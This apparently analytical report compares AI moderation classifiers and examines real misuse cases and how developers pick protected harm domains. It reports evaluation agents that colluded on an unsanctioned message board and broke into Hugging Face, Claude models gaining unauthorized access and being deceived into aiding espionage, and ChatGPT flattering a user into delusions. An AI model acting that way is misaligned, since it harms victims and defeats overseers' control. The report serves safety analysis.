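| RSafe with its own categories | 0.845 | 0.668 | 0.772 |
| RSafe with the test's categories | 0.899 | 0.717 | 0.823 |

The following recall and false-positive numbers are rough estimates calculated from the published accuracy figures and prompt counts. ShieldGemma caught about a third of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 940 harmless ones. Giving RSafe the test's categories raised its recall from about 66% to 76%, but also raised its false positives from about 35 to 60, so some of the improvement may come from RSafe flagging prompts more readily.

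The test is also weaker evidence about new harms than it seems. Zheng and colleagues present privacy and misinformation as categories that RSafe had not learned, but its training list includes both. In one of their examples, a user asks for quotations denying climate change, supposedly from a parallel universe. RSafe allowed the request when given its own list, which includes "Misinformation & Manipulation", and flagged it when given the test's list, which has a similar category under another name. In another example, the user asks for Superman's home address. RSafe flagged this as a privacy violation when given the test's categories, which the test counts as correct, though most people would call it a false positive.

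RSafe evidently adapts to another organization's labels, but this doesn't show how it would handle a harm unlike any in its training. Llama Guard 3, a fixed-category model, also matched RSafe's overall score when RSafe used its own list. ShieldGemma's poor result may therefore be due more to its narrow training than to its fixed categories.

### Leaving whole categories out

A cleaner test removes a harm from the training data and measures how much worse the classifier becomes at detecting it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* did this for four topics, using a small classifier that doesn't take policies as input. The F1 score on the omitted topic fell only from 89.9% to 88.9% for fraud, stayed at 98.9% for disinformation, and rose from 98.7% to 100% for violence. It fell sharply only for copyright violations.

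This result is encouraging for fraud detection. The classifier probably generalized to fraud because it learned a single distinction between safe and unsafe from many other topics, some of them close to fraud. Anthropic, by contrast, trained its chemical weapons classifier to let fraud through. A fixed-category classifier can therefore generalize quite well if its developer wants it to. However, the experiment used ordinary test prompts and didn't measure how well the classifier resisted attackers who adapted to it.

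*PolicyMem* (2026) went further and removed a whole taxonomy, or system of harm categories, at a time, training on four and testing on the fifth. The average chance of ranking a random harmful example above a random harmless one fell only from 95.8% to 93.0%. But different taxonomies often cover the same harms under different names, so the small drop may be weak evidence about performance on new harms. *Shieldstral* (2026) states that its test categories differ from its training categories in name, scope and detail but cover similar harms. For instance, its training data had one broad crime category, which the test split into property crime, cybercrime and drug crime.

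Results are worse when the rules change more than the subject does. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), researchers trained image classifiers on one of five policies, from very permissive to very restrictive, and tested them on all five. Classifiers trained on either extreme did much worse on the other policies. Adding written policies to the training data does not fully solve this problem. In *UniGuard* (2026), it raised the score on a test with matching policies from 64.78 to 70.26 but made little difference on two other tests.

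### What gpt-oss-safeguard does

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator gives the model a policy and the content to classify. The model returns a verdict and its reasoning, and the operator decides what to do with them. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating without training a classifier.

OpenAI developed the approach for an internal model called Safety Reasoner. It trained that model to apply policies by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once:

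| Model | All policies judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores look low because a single wrong judgement makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judges each of k policies correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability aᵏ. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but with five, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the models had seen these policies in training, so the scores don't clearly measure accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

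OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It also warns that the model's reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model applied the policy as written.

The other drawback OpenAI names is the compute required. Safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. Fixed classifiers need much less. Small versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard take about 58 milliseconds per prompt on an Nvidia H100 chip. On an older A100, a small policy-reading model tested by Li and colleagues averaged 0.23 seconds, while one that wrote out its reasoning took 8.4 seconds. Processing 10 million exchanges a day, one at a time, would require about 7, 27 and 970 chips respectively at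 these speeds. Real systems process many exchanges together and need fewer chips, but the differences are still large. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy-reading model that takes less than 200 milliseconds, but also states that real-time filtering requires 100 milliseconds or less.

### Whether the policy decides the verdict

A policy-reading model might ignore parts of its policy and rely on what it learned in training. Li and colleagues tested for this by taking content that broke a rule and deleting only that rule. The content was now acceptable, so the verdict should have changed to safe. A general model made this change 82% of the time when it reasoned first and 64% of the time when it didn't. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized policy-reading model, did so only 36% of the time. Rearranging the rules without changing their meaning also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy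 by 7.4 percentage points.

This habit might help with a new harm that resembles an old one, since the model may flag it before anyone writes a rule. It causes trouble when an operator wants to permit something, as when a security company lets its staff discuss malware. Operators also can't rely on the habit for protection, because the models labeled nearly everything safe when Li and colleagues removed the whole policy.

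### Adding one new harm

Suppose people start using a chatbot to write letters in which they pose as a bank's bereavement team and ask recently widowed people for their account details. This case and the policy below are invented.

To add a new harm to a fixed-category classifier, the developer defines it and collects perhaps several thousand examples. These must include genuine bank letters, or the classifier may learn to block any message about a dead customer's account. The developer then retrains the classifier, chooses a threshold and checks that the older categories still work. A developer using Anthropic's method could generate the examples from a rewritten constitution, but would still have to retrain. If the original training covered fraud broadly, the classifier may already catch many of the fraudulent letters.

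With a policy-reading model, the operator could write:

*Block requests for messages that impersonate a bank to obtain money or account details from a bereaved person. Allow templates for bank staff, advice on recognizing such messages, and news reporting.*

The operator could start using this the same day, though it would be wise to test it on a few hundred labelled examples first.

| Requirement | Fixed categories | Written policy |
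|---|---|---|
| A definition of the harm | Yes | Yes |
| Thousands of training examples | Yes | No |
| Labelled examples for testing | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining | Yes | No |
| Cost of checking each message | Usually lower | Usually higher |

Neither design solves the problem of dual use, and someone still has to notice a new harm before writing a rule for it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that operators who can't identify the right categories don't get the full benefit of RSafe.

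OpenAI uses a similar model in the second tier of its biology and cyber monitor. The policy paragraph would have no effect there unless OpenAI also extended the first tier to fraud.

Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make an even bolder claim in *SHARD*, that adding a harm domain "requires only defining a category name". SHARD trains a chatbot to give safe, useful answers to sensitive questions instead of refusing them, and is not a moderation model. Another AI model turns the name of a harm category into detailed guidelines for rewriting the questions, so a new name is enough to produce new guidelines.

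Writing guidelines for a new category is not enough for the whole system to handle it, because SHARD sorts unlabelled questions with a classifier that knows only five categories and would need retraining to recognize a sixth. The classifier was right 89.6% of the time in a test on those five. The system could fall back on its general guidelines, but in one test with a small model, removing the category guidelines reduced the share of answers judged more helpful than the originals from 65.3% to 46.2%. The loss was smaller or absent in some other tests. Manoranjan and colleagues report no experiment with a new category, so their claim is plausible for writing guidelines, but whether the system would protect against a new harm is untested.

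### The price of flexibility in protected domains

Flexible moderation models can be somewhat less accurate on familiar harms. On OpenAI's public moderation test, which covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, ShieldGemma had an F1 score of 0.796 and RSafe 0.764. These subjects are close to ShieldGemma's four categories, so its narrow training was much less of a handicap. But the difference is small, and the models also differ in size and training data.

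Covering many harms with one model may reduce accuracy. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 32,460 examples in 15 harm categories and concluded that a single model has difficulty learning the different boundaries each domain needs. They propose sending each request to a specialist classifier and adding new ones as new threats appear. This would preserve the accuracy of a dedicated biology classifier, but each new harm would still need training data.

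Attacks using disguised prompts lowered RSafe's F1 score by about 0.18 with either list of categories, compared with 0.26 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.28 for ShieldGemma. This favours RSafe, but the test used a fixed set of prompts rather than adapting them to each model.

A policy-reading model receives its rules and the attacker's text together, so it has the added weakness that the text might override the rules. OpenAI tested whether users could make gpt-oss-safeguard disobey a developer's instruction not to output a particular phrase. The smaller version resisted 43.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the model it was built from. The test used the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could change a moderation verdict. The result is still a good reason to measure that before relying on such a model against determined attackers.

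None of these studies attacks a policy-reading model and a dedicated weapons classifier under the same conditions. But a developer could use both, keeping its biology classifier and adding a policy-reading model for fraud and harassment, where protection is weaker. The biology protection would stay the same, and the main drawbacks would be extra compute and more false positives.

### From ordinary content to expert requests

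Results on ordinary content are weak evidence of how these models would handle expert biology or cyber requests. CoPE, for example, is at least as accurate as frontier models in its developers' tests, but those tests cover hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxic language. Most adults can recognize a threat, but it takes expertise to recognize that a change to a laboratory protocol makes a virus more dangerous, and a policy that forbids such changes doesn't provide that expertise.

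*Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a rare result on technical material. Its model checks content against an editable tree of policies in about 240 milliseconds. The model was 96.86% accurate at judging whether single pieces of code in a public dataset were vulnerable, but only 50.00% accurate on pairs of vulnerable code and its repaired version, which is what a model would score by giving both versions the same answer. The high score on single pieces could also be misleading, because if few of them are vulnerable, a model can do well by calling nearly everything safe. A cyber safeguard may need to notice equally small technical differences, although recognizing a malicious request is a different task from finding a flaw in code.

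OpenAI's two-tier monitor caught most of the difficult biology and cyber cases in the company's tests, which is better evidence that a policy-reading model can help with expert requests. But the monitor's model works from a detailed taxonomy of threats, which is much more information than a category name or a single paragraph.

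## Harms that occurred outside the protected domains

Experiments can show that a safeguard would let a harmful request through, but not how often people make such requests or who is harmed by them. Since 2025, criminals and spies have used Claude to run hacking campaigns, nine US states have sued OpenAI over deaths, delusions and bad medical advice, and OpenAI's own agents have broken into another company's systems. None of these events involved biological or chemical weapons, the domains that developers protected first.

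### Two hacking campaigns run with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later, describes a spying operation that used the same tool.

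| | Data extortion (August report) | Espionage (November report) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One criminal | A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state |
| Targets | At least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies | About 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies |
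| Reported results | Stolen medical, financial and government records; ransom demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
| How Anthropic noticed | Not stated | The activity went on long enough to trigger detection |
| Response | Banned the accounts; began work on a classifier for this kind of activity and another detection method | Banned accounts during a ten-day investigation; improved its cyber classifiers; began building early-warning systems |

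Both accounts rest on Anthropic's own records, which show only what attackers did through Claude. The company doesn't say whether any extortion victim paid. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in the espionage campaign, but Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so the attackers had to check everything.

Anthropic treated cybersecurity as only partly a protected domain at the time. The company tested new models for dangerous cyber abilities before release, as it did for weapons, but the constitutional classifiers it activated in May 2025 blocked only biological weapons content.

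Other classifiers did monitor for cyber misuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025), they could detect in real time a suspected attempt to write malware and add instructions that steered Claude's answer. The company could stop Claude from answering altogether only "in a narrow set of cases", which it didn't list. It also summarized users' activity to look for hacking that became obvious only across many exchanges.

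Anthropic had real-time detection for cyber misuse, but there is no public sign that it had a dedicated block like the one for biology. It may have blocked some malware requests under the narrow exception. Dedicated protections came later. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was adding probes for cyber misuse and expanding its ability to block malicious traffic, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers followed in June.

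These cases are good evidence of a gap in protection, but weaker evidence that a copy of the biology safeguard would have closed it. The spies had convinced Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, and each step looked legitimate by itself, so a classifier judging one exchange at a time might have allowed most of the steps. There is also no sign that the work on biology had made Claude easier to misuse for hacking.

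### Misuse after the cyber classifiers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, the models with the strongest cyber safeguards. The attackers in its case studies used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

That could mean the new classifiers work, but Fable 5 was available for only about a quarter of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Attackers also did serious damage with the other models. One operation that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, and an affiliate of a criminal group took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company.

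Fable's safeguards may have displaced some of these attackers to other Claude models, but Anthropic hasn't published figures that could test this, such as how many of the accounts it banned had tried Fable first. The report's seven kinds of harm also include biological misuse, so people still attempt misuse in the domain with the oldest dedicated protection.

### Fraud that looks like ordinary work

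Fraud without malware was not among the protected domains in 2025, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers still do not cover it. The company's August 2025 report describes a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that create false identities. The 2026 report adds a network of fake dating apps.

The 2025 report also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false pretences, earning money for their government's weapons programmes. Anthropic categorised 61% of their activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26% as general programming. A classifier would have had no reason to block most of this, because the same requests from an honest programmer would be harmless.

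Anthropic found the accounts by following up on public reports of the scheme, then found more by sharing information with other organisations. A developer that added fraud to its domain list could still miss this operation unless it also investigated who was using the accounts.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged dangers. The Florida Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, deceived consumers about the chatbot's safety and created a public nuisance. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their own consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to hurt themselves or others.

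Much of this is allegation. Florida pleads everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief", and it takes many of its examples from press articles and private lawsuits. The deaths it describes did happen, but ChatGPT's role in them is in doubt.

In 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The state of Florida alleges that ChatGPT answered his questions about weapons and about how much attention a shooting would attract. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible and says it only provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

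OpenAI's defence resembles the uplift argument for a short domain list, since facts anyone can look up add little to what an attacker could already do. Florida's case depends more on the conversation as a whole. If a user asks about notoriety, then weapons, then crowds, the sequence is a clear warning even if every answer is public knowledge. A classifier that looks for dangerous information would tend to miss this. OpenAI's newer safeguard, which combines warning signs across conversations, is closer to what this case required.

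Some other alleged harms don't involve a request for forbidden information. Florida describes a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he and ChatGPT had made world-changing mathematical discoveries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chats and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Such agreement may not be limited to delusional conversations. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 chats, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". If the cause is a general tendency to please users, fixing it requires changing how the model behaves in every conversation. Hardening the model against jailbreaks wouldn't help a user like Brooks, who wasn't trying to get past a safeguard.

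### OpenAI's safeguards and its reply

OpenAI had dedicated monitors for biology and cyber but not for violence, self-harm or medical advice, where refusal training and general moderation still applied. The company has also added measures for young users. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan it. Florida objects that the controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

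*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed these with ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. In response to the October suits, the company said that its protections for young people are "industry-leading", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It wants states to pursue rules for the whole industry.

OpenAI also pointed out that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This doesn't answer the allegations, because a few users could still spend hours a day in harmful conversations. But the average is relevant to how common the problem is, which the lawsuits don't estimate.

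Controlled studies would help, but the available ones don't closely match the allegations. Florida cites a randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which, by the state's account, people using AI chatbots got the wrong diagnosis about as often as people trying to diagnose themselves. That result undermines any claim that chatbots make people better at diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they make people worse. A chatbot could still cause harm if people trusted its mistakes more than their own.

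Evidence on violent planning is more limited. Florida cites a Mother Jones reporter who simulated planning a mass shooting and got approving advice about a weapon, but one reporter's conversations can't establish how often this happens. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were more systematic, but the company released both models after the events in Florida's complaint, so the results are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaved then.

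### A break-in that no user requested

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

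OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". States suing the company in October also cited the danger of AI agents that hack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Cybersecurity was already on OpenAI's list of protected domains, so adding a domain would not have prevented this attack. A list of forbidden requests works by identifying users who want something harmful. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only within a test, and the agents went beyond it. A classifier that judged only the original request would have had to block a legitimate evaluation to prevent the attack.

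Anthropic has had the same kind of failure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Preventing such failures requires isolating agents properly and monitoring what they do. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Such monitoring could catch an agent exceeding its instructions in any domain.

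### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

People who favour a short list of protected domains can accept that all these harms matter and still reserve the strongest protection for threats to thousands of lives. Other protections applied in most of these cases, and developers strengthened them afterwards.

That defence is strongest where a later response can limit the damage. Anthropic could ban the extortionist and warn others, though it couldn't recover the stolen records. The harm from the espionage campaign is harder to bound, because stolen government information can do damage that nobody traces back to the theft. When someone dies after a conversation with a chatbot, improving the safeguards later can't undo the death.

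The number of recorded incidents can't settle the dispute, partly because it depends on how hard people look. Multiplying the expected number of successful misuses, n × p, by d, the chance that anyone detects and reports each one, gives

expected number of reported harms = n × p × d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 misuses succeed in a year and investigators report 20% of them, or 200. The next year, better safeguards reduce successful misuses to 600, while better detection raises the reported share to 50%. Reports rise from 200 to 300 even though successful misuses have fallen by 40%.

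Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. This shows that attempts are common, but the figure includes only accounts that the company's automated safeguards and investigators found, and some of those accounts may not have harmed anyone. The published case studies are even less representative, since Anthropic chose them for being notable and novel. Lawsuits are also a selective source, because people file them over conversations that ended badly and not over those in which a chatbot persuaded someone to seek help.

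Prevented catastrophes don't appear in the record at all. Suppose that safeguards reduce the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to zero. On average they save 100 lives a year. But even without them, the chance of getting through ten years with no such attack would be

0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost equally likely with or without the safeguards. The absence of a catastrophe in biology is not evidence that the safeguards there work or that they are wasted. The record would look the same if the true reduction in risk were 1 in 10 million, in which case the safeguards would save an average of one life every ten years.

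## How domain lists are chosen and how they should be updated

Developers and lawmakers can't determine which harms deserve the strongest protection by counting past incidents, so they rely on written criteria and a good deal of judgement. The main published lists all include biological weapons, but they differ over cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation. Much of the disagreement comes from different thresholds for how much harm a domain must involve to qualify.

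### The lists in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests every frontier model for abilities in these areas before release and prepares safeguards in advance. It also studies five Research Categories, which it doesn't yet treat as strictly. One is nuclear and radiological weapons, and the other four concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as deliberately underperforming in safety tests.

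Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also has a combined category for AI research and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks.

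Public rules also name domains. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also requires developers to look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers AI systems that escape human control and expert-level help with CBRN weapons. It also covers cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretences, when an AI system commits them without meaningful human oversight.

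The table gives the year in which each domain first appeared on each list.

| Domain | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 2023 | 2024 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | 2023; research only since 2025 | 2025 | Not in current policy | 2025 | 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | 2023 | 2024 | No threshold | 2025 | 2025, if the AI acts without oversight |
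| Manipulation or persuasion | 2023; removed in 2025 | 2025 | No | 2025 | No |
| AI research or loss of control | 2023 | 2024 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Fraud | No | No | No | Not by name | 2025, if the AI acts without oversight |

Of these lists, only SB 53's names a form of fraud. Its clause applies only when an AI system runs a scam without human supervision, so it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam letters. The same condition limits the clause on cyberattacks. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, people directed the operation and checked Claude's findings, so the clause might not have applied however much damage the campaign did.

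### One company, several lists

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI moved them to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

A year later, manipulation was on an OpenAI list again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and SB 53, covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three risk tiers for each of the other domains but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. A domain can therefore be on a list without having a threshold, let alone a dedicated classifier. When OpenAI (2026) announced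 the framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Anthropic's lists differ even more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out cyberattacks, but its compliance framework for SB 53 includes them. Anthropic (2026) also includes them in a policy proposal, asking governments to focus on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. Some of the company's strictest classifiers, those on Claude Fable 5, also block cyber misuse.

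The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that Anthropic still excluded cyber risks from the core threats in its August assessment. He understood the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought the company needed to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does deal with them through its classifiers and compliance framework, but the exclusion still matters because the company uses its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

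The legal lists also require less of developers than they might seem to. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce the listed risks, along with the results, and to report major incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this transparency is useful but insufficient, and Anthropic agrees that transparency alone is not enough.

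### How much harm is enough

The lists use very different measures of severity:

| List | Harm that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Generally, existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe" harm, with no figure; a lower level for "significant" harm in some domains |
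| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would reach five times the damage threshold in California's SB 53 but fall far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such differences in threshold probably explain much of why Anthropic names cyberattacks in its proposal to governments, which defines catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but not in its own scaling policy.

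A domain list can include less severe risks at a lower level instead of either excluding them or treating them as severe. In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe, with proportionate safeguards. It has set these levels for CBRN weapons and for AI research and misalignment, and says it may add others. A similar level for fraud would let a developer test for it and publish the results without treating it as a risk on the scale of a pandemic.

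### Criteria for choosing a domain

OpenAI publishes the most explicit criteria. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable way for frontier AI to cause severe harm in the area.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach the framework's bar.
- *Net new*: people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
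- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Anthropic's proposal to governments uses a shorter test, which doesn't require a risk to be measurable. Anthropic chose the proposal's four risks because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI soon.

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories in 2025, explaining that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that materials such as plutonium or enriched uranium are hard to get. The difficulty of getting materials is a good reason to think that a chatbot adds little danger. Secrecy is a weaker reason, because a risk doesn't shrink when a company can't test for it. Still, a company that can't measure an ability can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration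 on a nuclear classifier suggests that government help can make up for some of the missing knowledge.

"Net new" is OpenAI's version of uplift, and it depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, so a domain doesn't drop off the list just because a competitor's model offers the same help. But Anthropic's launch rule for vulnerability-finding by Fable 5 used other current models as the baseline. A fixed baseline seems better for deciding which domains belong on a list, while a current one seems better for deciding whether a particular block is still useful.

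Manipulation shows how important the last criterion is. Google DeepMind also thinks that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it treats these as reasons for lighter security and keeps the domain on its list. It labels the threshold exploratory. When Google DeepMind added the domain, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that it had developed new evaluations with human participants, so researchers can at least try to measure persuasion.

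### Scoring fraud and offensive cyber

Applying OpenAI's criteria to two domains shows where the criteria require judgement. The scores below are illustrative, and OpenAI has not published a score for fraud.

| Criterion | Offensive cyber | Fraud | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, for ordinary losses | Whether the route has to lead all the way to severe harm |
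| Measurable | Yes, with hacking tasks | Partly | Whether tests on volunteers predict how real victims behave |
| Severe | Yes, for attacks on critical systems | Only if many cases count together | Whether to add up separate crimes |
| Net new | Yes, if AI removes the need for experts | Arguable | How precisely one describes the harm |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, for some attacks | Probably not | Whether to judge each victim's loss or the total |

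Offensive cyber qualifies because OpenAI can point to a single attack that meets the threshold, such as one on military or industrial systems. Most hacking is far less serious, but the safeguards also apply to much of it.

Fraud has no obvious equivalent. If each victim lost $10,000, a fraudster would need 20 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses. Many criminals using AI might reach that total over several years, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't specify whether these losses would be added together. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. To exceed its $1 billion threshold at $10,000 per victim, a fraud would need just over 100,000 victims in what a court would accept as one incident.

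A domain's "net new" score can depend on how the harm is described. Fraud fails if the harm is described as "romance scams", which existed long before 2021. It might pass if the harm is described as one person conducting thousands of tailored conversations at once, in any language, for a few dollars each. OpenAI's wording allows for the second description, because the test is whether the same actor could already do the same harm at that scale and cost.

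Fraud meets the last criterion least well. The criterion concerns severe harm, and in fraud only the total harm is severe, which builds up slowly enough for banks, police and developers to respond. A victim may lose their savings in an afternoon and never recover them, but the criterion does not concern losses on that scale.

On the most natural reading, OpenAI's list excludes fraud because fraud doesn't meet the criteria for severity and speed. Someone who added up the losses and judged irreversibility for each victim could reach the opposite result from the same criteria. A developer that publishes its criteria should therefore also publish how it scored the domains it rejected. OpenAI did this briefly for persuasion in 2025.

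### When a dedicated block is worth its cost

OpenAI's criteria leave out how much legitimate use a domain has and how much harm false positives do, both of which have come up in every domain so far. That omission is reasonable if a company uses the list only to decide what to test, but it matters much more when the company decides whether to build a classifier. A dangerous domain with a lot of legitimate use may be worth testing but still be a poor candidate for strict blocking.

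A rough comparison brings the considerations together. A classifier is worth having if

h × r × u × L > b × f × c.

On the left, h is the number of harmful requests a year, r is the classifier's recall, u is the chance that an answer leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened, and L is the loss when it does. On the right, b is the number of harmless requests in the domain, f is the false positive rate, and c is the loss from one false block. All the figures below are invented.

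| | Biology | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests a year (h) | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that an answer causes added harm (u) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss when it does (L) | $1 trillion | $5,000 |
| Loss prevented at 90% recall | $900 million | $45 million |
| Harmless requests a year (b) | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Cost of false blocks, at a 1% rate and $20 each | $10 million | $200 million |

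With these numbers, the biology classifier is easily worth its cost and the fraud classifier is not. But if engineers cut the fraud classifier's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, its false blocks would cost $20 million and it would become worthwhile, even though fraud would be no more dangerous than before. A developer that rejected a classifier because of its cost should therefore reconsider whenever its classifiers improve.

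The biology result is uncertain because it depends on u, a chance that nobody can measure well. If u were 1 in 10 million, the classifier would prevent $9 million of losses at a cost of $10 million. The calculation also leaves out who is harmed. Users lose a little time to false blocks, while fraud victims and people in a pandemic may never have used the model, so a developer that counted only its own customers' complaints would block too little.

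### What should prompt a change

The published policies and recent events suggest five triggers for reviewing a domain list. Examples of each exist, but no study has compared how well the triggers work.

*Capability results* can trigger a quick response. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of test results. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to allow for progress between one round of tests and the next. But companies mostly write such tests for domains they already track. The tests that led OpenAI to raise the level for cyber, a listed domain, would not have revealed a domain missing from the list.

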